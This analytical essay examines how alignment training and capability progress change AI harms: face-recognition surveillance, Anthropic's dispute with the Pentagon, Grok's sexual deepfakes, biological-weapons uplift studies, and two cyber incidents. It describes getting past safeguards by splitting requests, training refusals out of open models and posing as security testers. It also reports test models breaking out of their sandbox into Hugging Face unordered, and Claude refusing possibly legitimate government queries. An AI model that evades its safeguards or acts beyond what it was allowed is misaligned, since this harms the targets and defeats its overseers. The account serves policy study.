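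More accurate software doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of wrongful arrests. Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches a year for people who are not in its photo database, and 1% of them return a false match. Detectives then have 100 innocent people to look at. If the rate falls to 0.2%, they have 20. But if the force runs ten times as many searches because the software is better, they have 200. The number of wrongful arrests also depends on whether detectives look for other evidence before they arrest anyone.

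The effect on tracking is less ambiguous. Imagine a protester who walks past ten cameras on her way home. If each camera has an 80% chance of recognising her, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Suppose a face recognition system has a 99% chance of identifying a woman at each camera she passes. If its errors are independent, the chance that it identifies her at all ten cameras on her route is about 90%. These numbers are invented, but accuracy does compound across cameras, so a modest improvement at each one can turn a patchy record of her movements into a nearly complete one. Greater accuracy therefore weakens campaigns based on the technology's errors, but it gives people who object to the police knowing where everyone goes more reason to oppose face recognition.

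### Reading what people write

Cameras record where people are, but a state that wants to know what they think has to read their messages. For a long time, a shortage of readers limited how many it could read. An agency that intercepts a million messages a day would need 1,000 analysts if each could read 1,000. If a language model processed every message and selected the 1,000 most interesting, the agency would need only one analyst.

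Alignment work can both increase and reduce the harm from message surveillance. A base model can sort messages if someone skilled gives it enough examples, but with a model trained to follow instructions, an official without that skill can simply ask for everyone who mentions Saturday's march. Under the same-pace baseline, instruction training therefore increases the harm, while training models to refuse such requests can reduce it.

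However, a patient agency can often get around a model's refusals. A request to summarise a conversation looks the same whether it comes from a company's lawyer or from the secret police, and an agency can divide the job into many such requests. It can also download an open-weight model and train the refusals away. A provider that knows who its customer is can do more by writing limits into the contract or closing the account. Neither measure changes what the model tries to do, so by that test neither is alignment work, even when a company best known for alignment research does it.

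### Anthropic's refusal

The clearest public case of a provider refusing a government is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, now rebranded as the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the early history from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused.

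The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. But she wrote that the department was free to choose another AI vendor, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to decline, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

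The appeals court's reasoning depends on whose wishes an aligned model serves. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it doing tasks the company opposes. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a model whose developer might make it refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon, as a user, saw Claude as a risk because it obeys its developer, although that obedience could also protect the public from surveillance.

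There is some evidence that Claude's refusals hindered government work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither law firm's account connects the questions with surveillance, and they could just as easily have been harmless ones that Claude was wrong to refuse.

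There is no evidence that Anthropic's stand prevented any surveillance. Nobody in these accounts of the dispute names a programme that the department dropped, delayed or scaled down because it couldn't use Claude. The department's demand for "any lawful use" doesn't show that it was planning mass surveillance at home, since it also objected in principle to a vendor limiting its operations. If it did have such plans, the January directive required any replacement supplier to accept the term that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's limit also covered only surveillance of Americans, who are a minority of the people a military agency might watch.

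The someone-else baseline can be used to estimate how much harm a refusal prevents. Suppose a surveillance programme would do 10 units of harm a year, and a refusal leaves the agency without a suitable model for six months. The refusal prevents 5 units. If the replacement is also a tenth less effective, the refusal prevents one more unit in each later year. If an equally good model is ready on the day of the refusal, the refusal prevents nothing. The removal deadline suggests that the department expected to manage without Claude within six months, so any delay was probably short.

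A refusal could matter more if other companies copied it or if it led to a law. Other suppliers are less likely to copy Anthropic's refusal now that they have seen the company punished for it. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that Congress should set limits by law rather than leave people's privacy to closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. A law would bind the agency whichever model it used, including a face matcher that can't refuse requests.

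## Sexual deepfakes and the Grok image incident

Unlike a face matcher, an image generator takes instructions, so its provider can train it to refuse some of them, or can block the resulting images. These measures can limit sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images that undress a real person or put them in a sexual pose. In January 2026 the social network X restricted the Grok image generator, which had been undressing people in images on request. Researchers sampled its output before and after the restriction.

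### Tools that came with better image generation

Sexual deepfakes are older than chatbots that edit pictures. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, cite university researchers who counted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people on the forum MrDeepFakes at its peak in 2023. That forum allowed only celebrities as targets and charged for custom work. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a 4chan board where strangers make such images for free and anyone can be the target. It links the growing threat to image models such as Stable Diffusion and video models such as Wan. Both are open-weight, so people who had downloaded them could keep using them after MrDeepFakes closed in 2025.

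"Nudify" apps, which undress the person in a photograph, brought the same ability to people with no technical skill. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog group, found 55 of them on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. People of Color in Tech's *100-Plus “Nudify” Apps Found On Apple’s App Store And Google Play* (2026) gives TTP's estimates of 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse because one person can download several apps and some of the apps also make ordinary pictures.

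Face-swapping apps are another source of sexual deepfakes. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that most of the face-swapping apps in those stores lack adequate safeguards, and that the unsafe ones have been downloaded almost 60 million times from Google Play. In a separate audit, Indicator found at least 11,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2026. More than half were for websites or publishers it had already reported to Meta.

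Some of this abuse targets children. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) describes a TTP investigation that found 332 ads on Meta containing child sexual abuse material, many of them for nudify apps. Some of the ads used photographs of real children.

### The flood of images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for an altered version, which the account then posted publicly. The account was already posting images that digitally undressed women months before the scandal. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report on this by 404 Media. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website.

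Just before Christmas, X added an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on the platform, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then to 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

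Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 images, mostly from the last week of December. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored the account for 24 hours, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

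| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 6,700 an hour |

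The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children and treated swimwear as sexual. The daily totals differ less than the percentages, at about 160,000 for Oh, 200,000 for the New York Times and 270,000 for CCDH.

CCDH's figure for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports as a scaled-up total of 23,338, or about 231 images on X for each one in the sample. If the sample was random, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. CCDH also didn't look at the original photographs or the requests, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so it couldn't tell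 who had consented. Some users were presumably editing pictures of themselves, but 95% of the requests that AI Forensics collected were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that such edits were a small part of the total.

Regulators reacted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 5 January the British regulator Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which can end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day.

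On 14 or 15 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to DW, a further measure blocked all users from generating such images through Grok on X, but only in places where the images are illegal.

### Before and after the restrictions

The episode is a rough natural experiment because the restrictions on Grok changed while its abilities stayed much the same. Grok could still undress people after the restrictions, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that its website was producing full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than the images on X. Yet the share of the account's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from 53% in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January.

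The number of images showing people in minimal attire probably fell further than their share did, because the paywall also reduced the total number of images. If the total halved (an invented figure), the number of these images would have fallen by more than 90%.

It is harder to tell which restriction caused the fall in the share of sexual images. A paywall reduces the number of requests, but it changes that share only if subscribers ask for different things from other users. The fall therefore points to a filter or to refusals. But AI Forensics took its second sample at about the time X announced the block, so X may have switched the block on before announcing it, or an earlier, unannounced change may have been responsible. Demand may also have dropped because users tired of the joke, or because Musk had warned that people making illegal content would face consequences. No similar service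 ran without restrictions over the same fortnight, so there is nothing to compare Grok with.

People had been using Grok to digitally undress women since at least May, so a new ability can't explain all of December's fourteenfold jump in images. A button that made this easier and a post from the platform's owner probably explain much of it. For a harm like this, convenience and publicity can matter as much as the model's abilities.

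The biggest uncertainty is how many people simply went elsewhere. If $d$ is the share of the blocked images that people make with another tool instead, then

$$\text{images prevented} = \text{images blocked on X} \times (1-d)$$

If the restrictions blocked 200,000 images a day and people made 30% of them elsewhere, the restrictions prevented 140,000 a day. Nobody seems to have measured $d$, the share made elsewhere. It was probably well below 100%, because nudify apps were already easy to find in December and many people still waited until they could get an image by replying to a post. This is only a guess, since there is no daily count for the apps to compare with Grok's.

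Reuters tested Grok after X announced its restrictions and found that it still produced sexualised images, even when reporters warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated. This fits poorly with an October statement from Ofcom, which said that xAI had blocked the standalone service from making images of real people in revealing clothing at around the time the investigation opened. The block may not have fully worked, or xAI may have applied it only in some countries. Restricting Grok also didn't stop people from promoting other tools on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post there asking whether readers wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and says that X blocked his organisation's research into the problem.

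An image made with another tool may not do the same harm, however. The Grok account posted its images in public, often under the victim's own photograph, and some women told Fortune (2026) that X had ignored their reports. An image made in private doesn't have that immediate audience, but it may be more explicit, and its maker can still send it to the victim's classmates or employer. The restrictions on X therefore probably did some good even for women whose harassers switched to another tool, though it's hard to say how much.

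### Whose wishes Grok followed

Grok was aligned with its users in the narrow sense that it did what they asked. They could ask in plain words for it to put a woman from a photograph in a bikini, and it did so without having to be tricked. The harm fell on the woman, who had neither designed nor used Grok. Training Grok to follow users' instructions better would only have helped her harassers get the images they wanted.

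It is less clear whether Grok was also doing what its designers wanted. X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, but xAI had built and advertised Spicy Mode. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. Her article is an opinion piece, and some of its evidence comes from claims in lawsuits. But the account's output changed within about two weeks of the surge, which suggests that xAI could have limited it much earlier.

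Image generation made this harm possible, and MrDeepFakes hosted many sexual deepfakes made without chatbots. Training models to follow instructions probably increased the harm, since a user could get an edit by asking for it in a sentence. The January restrictions then reduced it on X, but alignment work may have contributed little to that reduction. The paywall was plainly a business decision, and if Grok's account on X and its website used the same underlying model, the difference between them came from the filters and settings around the model rather than from the model itself. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look identical to the user.

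### New laws and a new baseline

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Companies can't sell or run them in the EU, and nobody there may use them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudify apps off their services. There is no evidence yet of the ban's effects, and the guidelines explaining it are still in draft.

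The ban changes the baseline for judging a company's safeguards. In January, X's restrictions could be credited with any reduction in sexual deepfakes that the company would not otherwise have made. A European service that adds the same restrictions now is mostly doing what the law already requires, so its decision makes less difference. The ban will be much harder to enforce against someone running an open-weight model at home, because there is no company to fine and nobody else sees the request.

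Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law before it had enforced the old one. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. The Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December. Ofcom hadn't reached a provisional view by mid-October, nine months after opening its own investigation. Vergnolle is right that slow enforcement weakens any law, but AI Forensics points out that the Digital Services Act didn't cover Grok's website or apps, and Ofcom found a similar gap in British law. A ban on the tools themselves addresses that gap in the EU.

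President Trump signed the US Take It Down Act in May 2025. The law criminalizes publishing non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them on request, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The act was seven months old when the flood of images on X began, so it didn't deter everyone. One reason may be that lawyers usually read "intimate" as nude, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes, and many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis. There seems to be no published measurement of whether the removal rule has reduced the harm since the May 2026 deadline. Even if the rule works perfectly, a platform doesn't have to act until a victim finds the image and reports it.

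The EU's approach of targeting the tools depends heavily on the app stores, whose record is mixed. Tech Transparency Project (TTP)'s *Dangerous by Design* recounts that Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps after TTP's January findings. By April, TTP had found 38 nudify apps in the two stores, with 483 million downloads in total. Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to ‘nudify’ apps despite banning them* (2026) reports that the stores were helping users find them.

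## Help with biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill, and a chatbot mainly supplies the knowledge. Language models learn it from scientific text, so that part of the danger comes from capability progress. Alignment work affects who can use the knowledge, because helpfulness training makes it easier for a beginner to get and refusal training makes it harder. How much refusals help depends on how much the model would add to what a determined person can already find, and on how soon they could get the same help elsewhere.

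### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that debates about misuse should concentrate on marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

$$\text{Marginal risk} = E[\text{harm with the system}] - E[\text{harm with existing tools}]$$

They had open-weight models in mind, but the idea works for any system. Their framework has six steps:

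1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A beginner working alone needs different help from a state laboratory.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the system.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it, such as laws and controls on dangerous materials.
4. Look for evidence that the system adds risk on top of this.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
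6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete, including the one on biological weapons. They argue that the incomplete studies don't establish an added risk, not that they were wrong. On biological weapons, they cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information, and they add that information may not be the main obstacle. Both studies are now too old to be strong evidence about current models.

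Marginal risk compares the world with a system to the world without it, so it differs from the effect of alignment work. The invented figures below show how the two are related. Each row adds something to the row above.

| What a would-be attacker can use | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| The internet and libraries | 10 |
| A base model as well | 11 |
| The same model, trained to be helpful | 14 |
| The same model, also trained to refuse | 12 |
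| The same model, behind classifiers and account bans | 11 |

The finished chatbot has a marginal risk of 1 unit. Helpfulness training added 3 units of harm, which made refusals necessary, and refusal training removed 2. Both are alignment work, and together they leave the world 1 unit worse off than the base model did. Any estimate of alignment's effect on this risk should therefore include both.

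The safeguards in this example also can't prevent more than the 4 units that the helpful model adds, so their benefit depends largely on how much a model without safeguards would help a beginner.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to teach themselves five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Together the tasks stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

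In a randomized trial, 77 people could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants had no teacher and no written protocol, only the goal of each task. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

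Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks. The pooled results suggest that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners could do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28% could do it with a model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The data therefore fit anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance. But the group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which makes some benefit more likely than none.

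Hong and colleagues used commercial chatbots without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Developers had already trained these models to be helpful, and any refusal training would still have been in their parameters. The trial was probably closest to the third row of the table, the helpful model without refusals, because harmless materials and ordinary laboratory goals give a model little reason to refuse. It therefore measured neither raw capability nor the protected product that the public uses.

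The trial also can't show how much harm classifiers prevent. That would take a third group using the same models with the classifiers on, and preferably tasks the classifiers were designed to block, though such tasks would be hard to study ethically.

Participants in the study had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects. But a real attacker could use newer models and might be better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

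### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Some of the participants' reports support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people using the models became less confident in them over the weeks. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, neither better chatbots nor better refusals will make much difference.

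In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge this explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND, they went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, which needs no manual skill.

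The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

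The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone else. People who planned the work correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed there anyway. Still, some failures that seemed to show a lack of manual skill came from bad chatbot advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so capability progress alone has removed part of the obstacle. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full trial with 2026 models, so we can only guess how much more those models would help in the laboratory.

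Language models already help beginners a great deal with biology work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without access to models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access were about four times as accurate (4.16 times, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the beginners using them, so these beginners weren't getting all the help available.

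Zhang's participants used models with safeguards, yet 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The figure is worrying, but it is self-reported, and a provider may deliberately answer many such questions because students and doctors ask them too. It shows that the safeguards rarely hindered participants on these problems, not that they would fail against an explicit request for help making a weapon.

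### What the developers report

AI companies also assess the danger of their own models, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects several of their statements. Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make biological weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

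These are self-assessments, and a company that can't rule something out hasn't shown that it is true. Claude Opus 4 was also among the models in the Cambridge trial, which is about as close as anyone has come to an independent check. The trial is inconclusive because its interval is consistent with both Anthropic's worry and much less concern.

There is some evidence of attempted misuse. Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which people broke its rules in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低*. Anthropic said all the users were researchers outside the United States and that it had banned their accounts. The disclosure shows that the company's monitoring catches some violations, but not whether any of these people wanted a weapon or whether the bans stopped their work. Because they were trained scientists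 rather than beginners, the Cambridge trial is weak evidence of how much a model could help them.

In the same article, computational biologist David Kainer points out that malicious and legitimate research often use very similar methods of analysis. A classifier strict enough to stop every dangerous project would therefore also stop some useful ones. The safeguard would then harm any patients who wait longer for a treatment as a result.

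### Three kinds of safeguard

Refusal training, classifiers and removing dangerous texts from training data are all meant to stop the same answer from reaching the same person, but they act at different stages.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Effect once people can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | What the model tries to do | Weak, because retraining can overwrite it |
| Classifiers | Which requests and answers get through | None, unless whoever runs the model keeps them |
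| Filtering the training data | What the model knows | Much stronger, but incomplete |

Refusal training and classifiers leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this works by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models had the same design and the same amount of training, but some were trained on data that excluded documents on biological topics an attacker could use.

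The filter first searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms and passed more than 90% of documents straight away. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was about a dangerous topic, since many ordinary biology papers contain the same words. Together, the two stages took less than 1% of the computing used for training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a blunter filter that removed every document the word search had flagged, 8–9% of the total.

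O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but tends to go with dangerous knowledge. On the original question set, a model that always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options.

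On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. More importantly, they withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much training as models protected only by post-training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text, which businesses routinely do for innocent reasons, quickly wore away the post-training protection but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

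However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information by searching doesn't need the model much. This marginal-risk argument is only partly convincing, because a model can also explain and combine what a beginner finds but doesn't understand. None of the defences they tried withstood every combination of attacks. Multiple-choice scores on small models also don't show how much filtering would reduce the practical help that a much larger model could give.

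Filtering isn't alignment work if the test is whether a measure changes what the model tries to do. A filtered model may still try to help an attacker but lack the necessary knowledge. Filtering deliberately limits capability in one field, so any attack it prevents should be credited to safety engineering in general.

### Four months of delay

Safeguards on a company's chatbot lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model is available. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months.

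Suppose a closed model becomes able to give a beginner serious help on 1 January, and its safeguards work perfectly. If open-weight models are four months behind and nobody has filtered them, an attacker can get the same help on 1 May. The safeguards have delayed his access by four months. The harm they prevent is roughly

$$\text{harm prevented} = r \times L \times e$$

where $r$ is the extra harm per month that the help would cause, $L$ is the lag in months and $e$ is the share of harmful use that the safeguards stop. If the help would cause 1 unit of harm a month, perfect safeguards prevent 4 units in total. Safeguards that stop half of it prevent 2.

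This treats the danger as a single step, but models keep improving, so safeguards on closed models can always block some capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Suppose instead that the extra monthly harm grows by 0.1 units each month. After two years, unprotected use of the newest closed models would cause 2.4 units a month, while open-weight models four months older would cause 2.0. Perfect safeguards on the closed models would then prevent 0.4 units a month, or a sixth of the harm. After ten years they would still prevent 0.4 units a month, but out of 12, or a thirtieth. On these assumptions, the safeguards keep preventing harm, but a shrinking share of it.

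Four months is an average lag for general capability, and the lag differs by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. There seems to be no similar estimate for biology. Public tests may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are in practice. If the lag in biology were seven months, perfect safeguards in the one-step example would prevent 7 units instead of 4. That is a substantial difference, but the safeguards would still only cause a delay.

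A stronger objection is that developers of open-weight models can filter their training data too, so an open-weight model that matches a closed one in general ability needn't match it in dangerous biology. The delay would then last until the first release of an equally capable open-weight model trained on unfiltered data. If five developers caught up in general ability after four, five, six, eight and twelve months, and the first three had filtered their data effectively but the fourth had not, the delay would be eight months.

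Outsiders can't easily tell which developers filter well. Several have mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

The choice of baseline also affects whether a developer sees any danger in releasing a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, before its release, with models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI employees did the study, and its conclusion that the release would add little risk suited the company. Even so, this is the right comparison for deciding whether withholding gpt-oss would protect anyone.

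Comparing each new open-weight model with the best model already available is a poor guide to the risk added by the whole series of releases. If ten models in a row each add 3% to the existing risk, the total rises by 34%, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. A government that wants to know whether open-weight models are making the world more dangerous should also compare today's risk with the risk in a fixed year, such as the one before the first of these models appeared.

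The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. The fifth step of the framework is to assess how easily society can defend itself, and several defences lie outside the model. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Recent stories*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same article cites RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough and that governments need several, including restricted access to models, screening of ingredients and detection of misuse.

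Four months is too short to build a laboratory or pass most laws, but it could be long enough for suppliers to update a screening system they already run. If they do, some of the harm that refusals and classifiers postpone may never happen.

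## Two cyber incidents, one ordered by people and one not

Most evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from trials and companies' assessments of their own models, but for cyberattacks there are real incidents to study. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' computers. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

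Both attacks relied on the same kind of skill, which comes from capability progress. The hackers who used Claude ordered their attack, which makes it misuse, but nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, which makes it misalignment. A more obedient model probably wouldn't have broken into Hugging Face, but it might have been more useful to the hackers.

### Espionage with Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first suspicious activity to mid-September. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's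 account, Claude did 80–90% of the work, from researching the targets to preparing stolen data for collection.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the hackers lied about who they were. The law firm Paul, Weiss says they passed the work off as defensive security testing. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that once Anthropic understood what was happening, it banned the accounts, told the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added classifiers to catch similar abuse.

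Almost all of this comes from Anthropic's own account. Critics objected that its public report left out the technical traces that security companies normally publish, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and the fingerprints of their files. Without these traces, outsiders can't look for the same group elsewhere or check who was behind it. Anthropic also sells AI, and in the report it advised defenders to use more of it. But it also admitted that a hostile group had got past its safeguards, which it had little reason to invent. The basic story is probably true, but the attribution and the figure of 80–90% are much harder to assess.

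Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much Claude added. If a model does a share $s$ of the work, the same staff could in principle run

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as many operations, which is 5 times as many at 80% and 10 times at 90%. That is an upper limit. Hackers already automate some of the routine work with ordinary software, so Claude may have replaced other programs as well as people. The 30 organisations are also a count of attempts, and an attempt that fails does much less harm.

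A more capable Claude with the same alignment would have done more of the attackers' work and probably breached more of their targets. The effect of better alignment at the same level of skill is harder to predict, because it depends on whether Claude follows its users, who were the attackers, or Anthropic, which designed it. Following users' instructions more faithfully would have made Claude a better tool for spying, while following Anthropic's wishes more faithfully would have made it refuse, but only if it had identified who was asking. Anthropic presumably wants Claude to help real security firms test their clients' defences, which involves many of the same steps, so attackers who convincingly posed as such a firm could get help even from a model with exactly the goals Anthropic intended.

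The provider can spot the lie more easily because it can compare activity across accounts and ask customers to prove that they work for a security firm before giving them access to risky functions. But these measures only delay a determined group, which can wait for an equally capable open-weight model or, with state backing, build its own.

### How the attack on Hugging Face happened

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests from customers.

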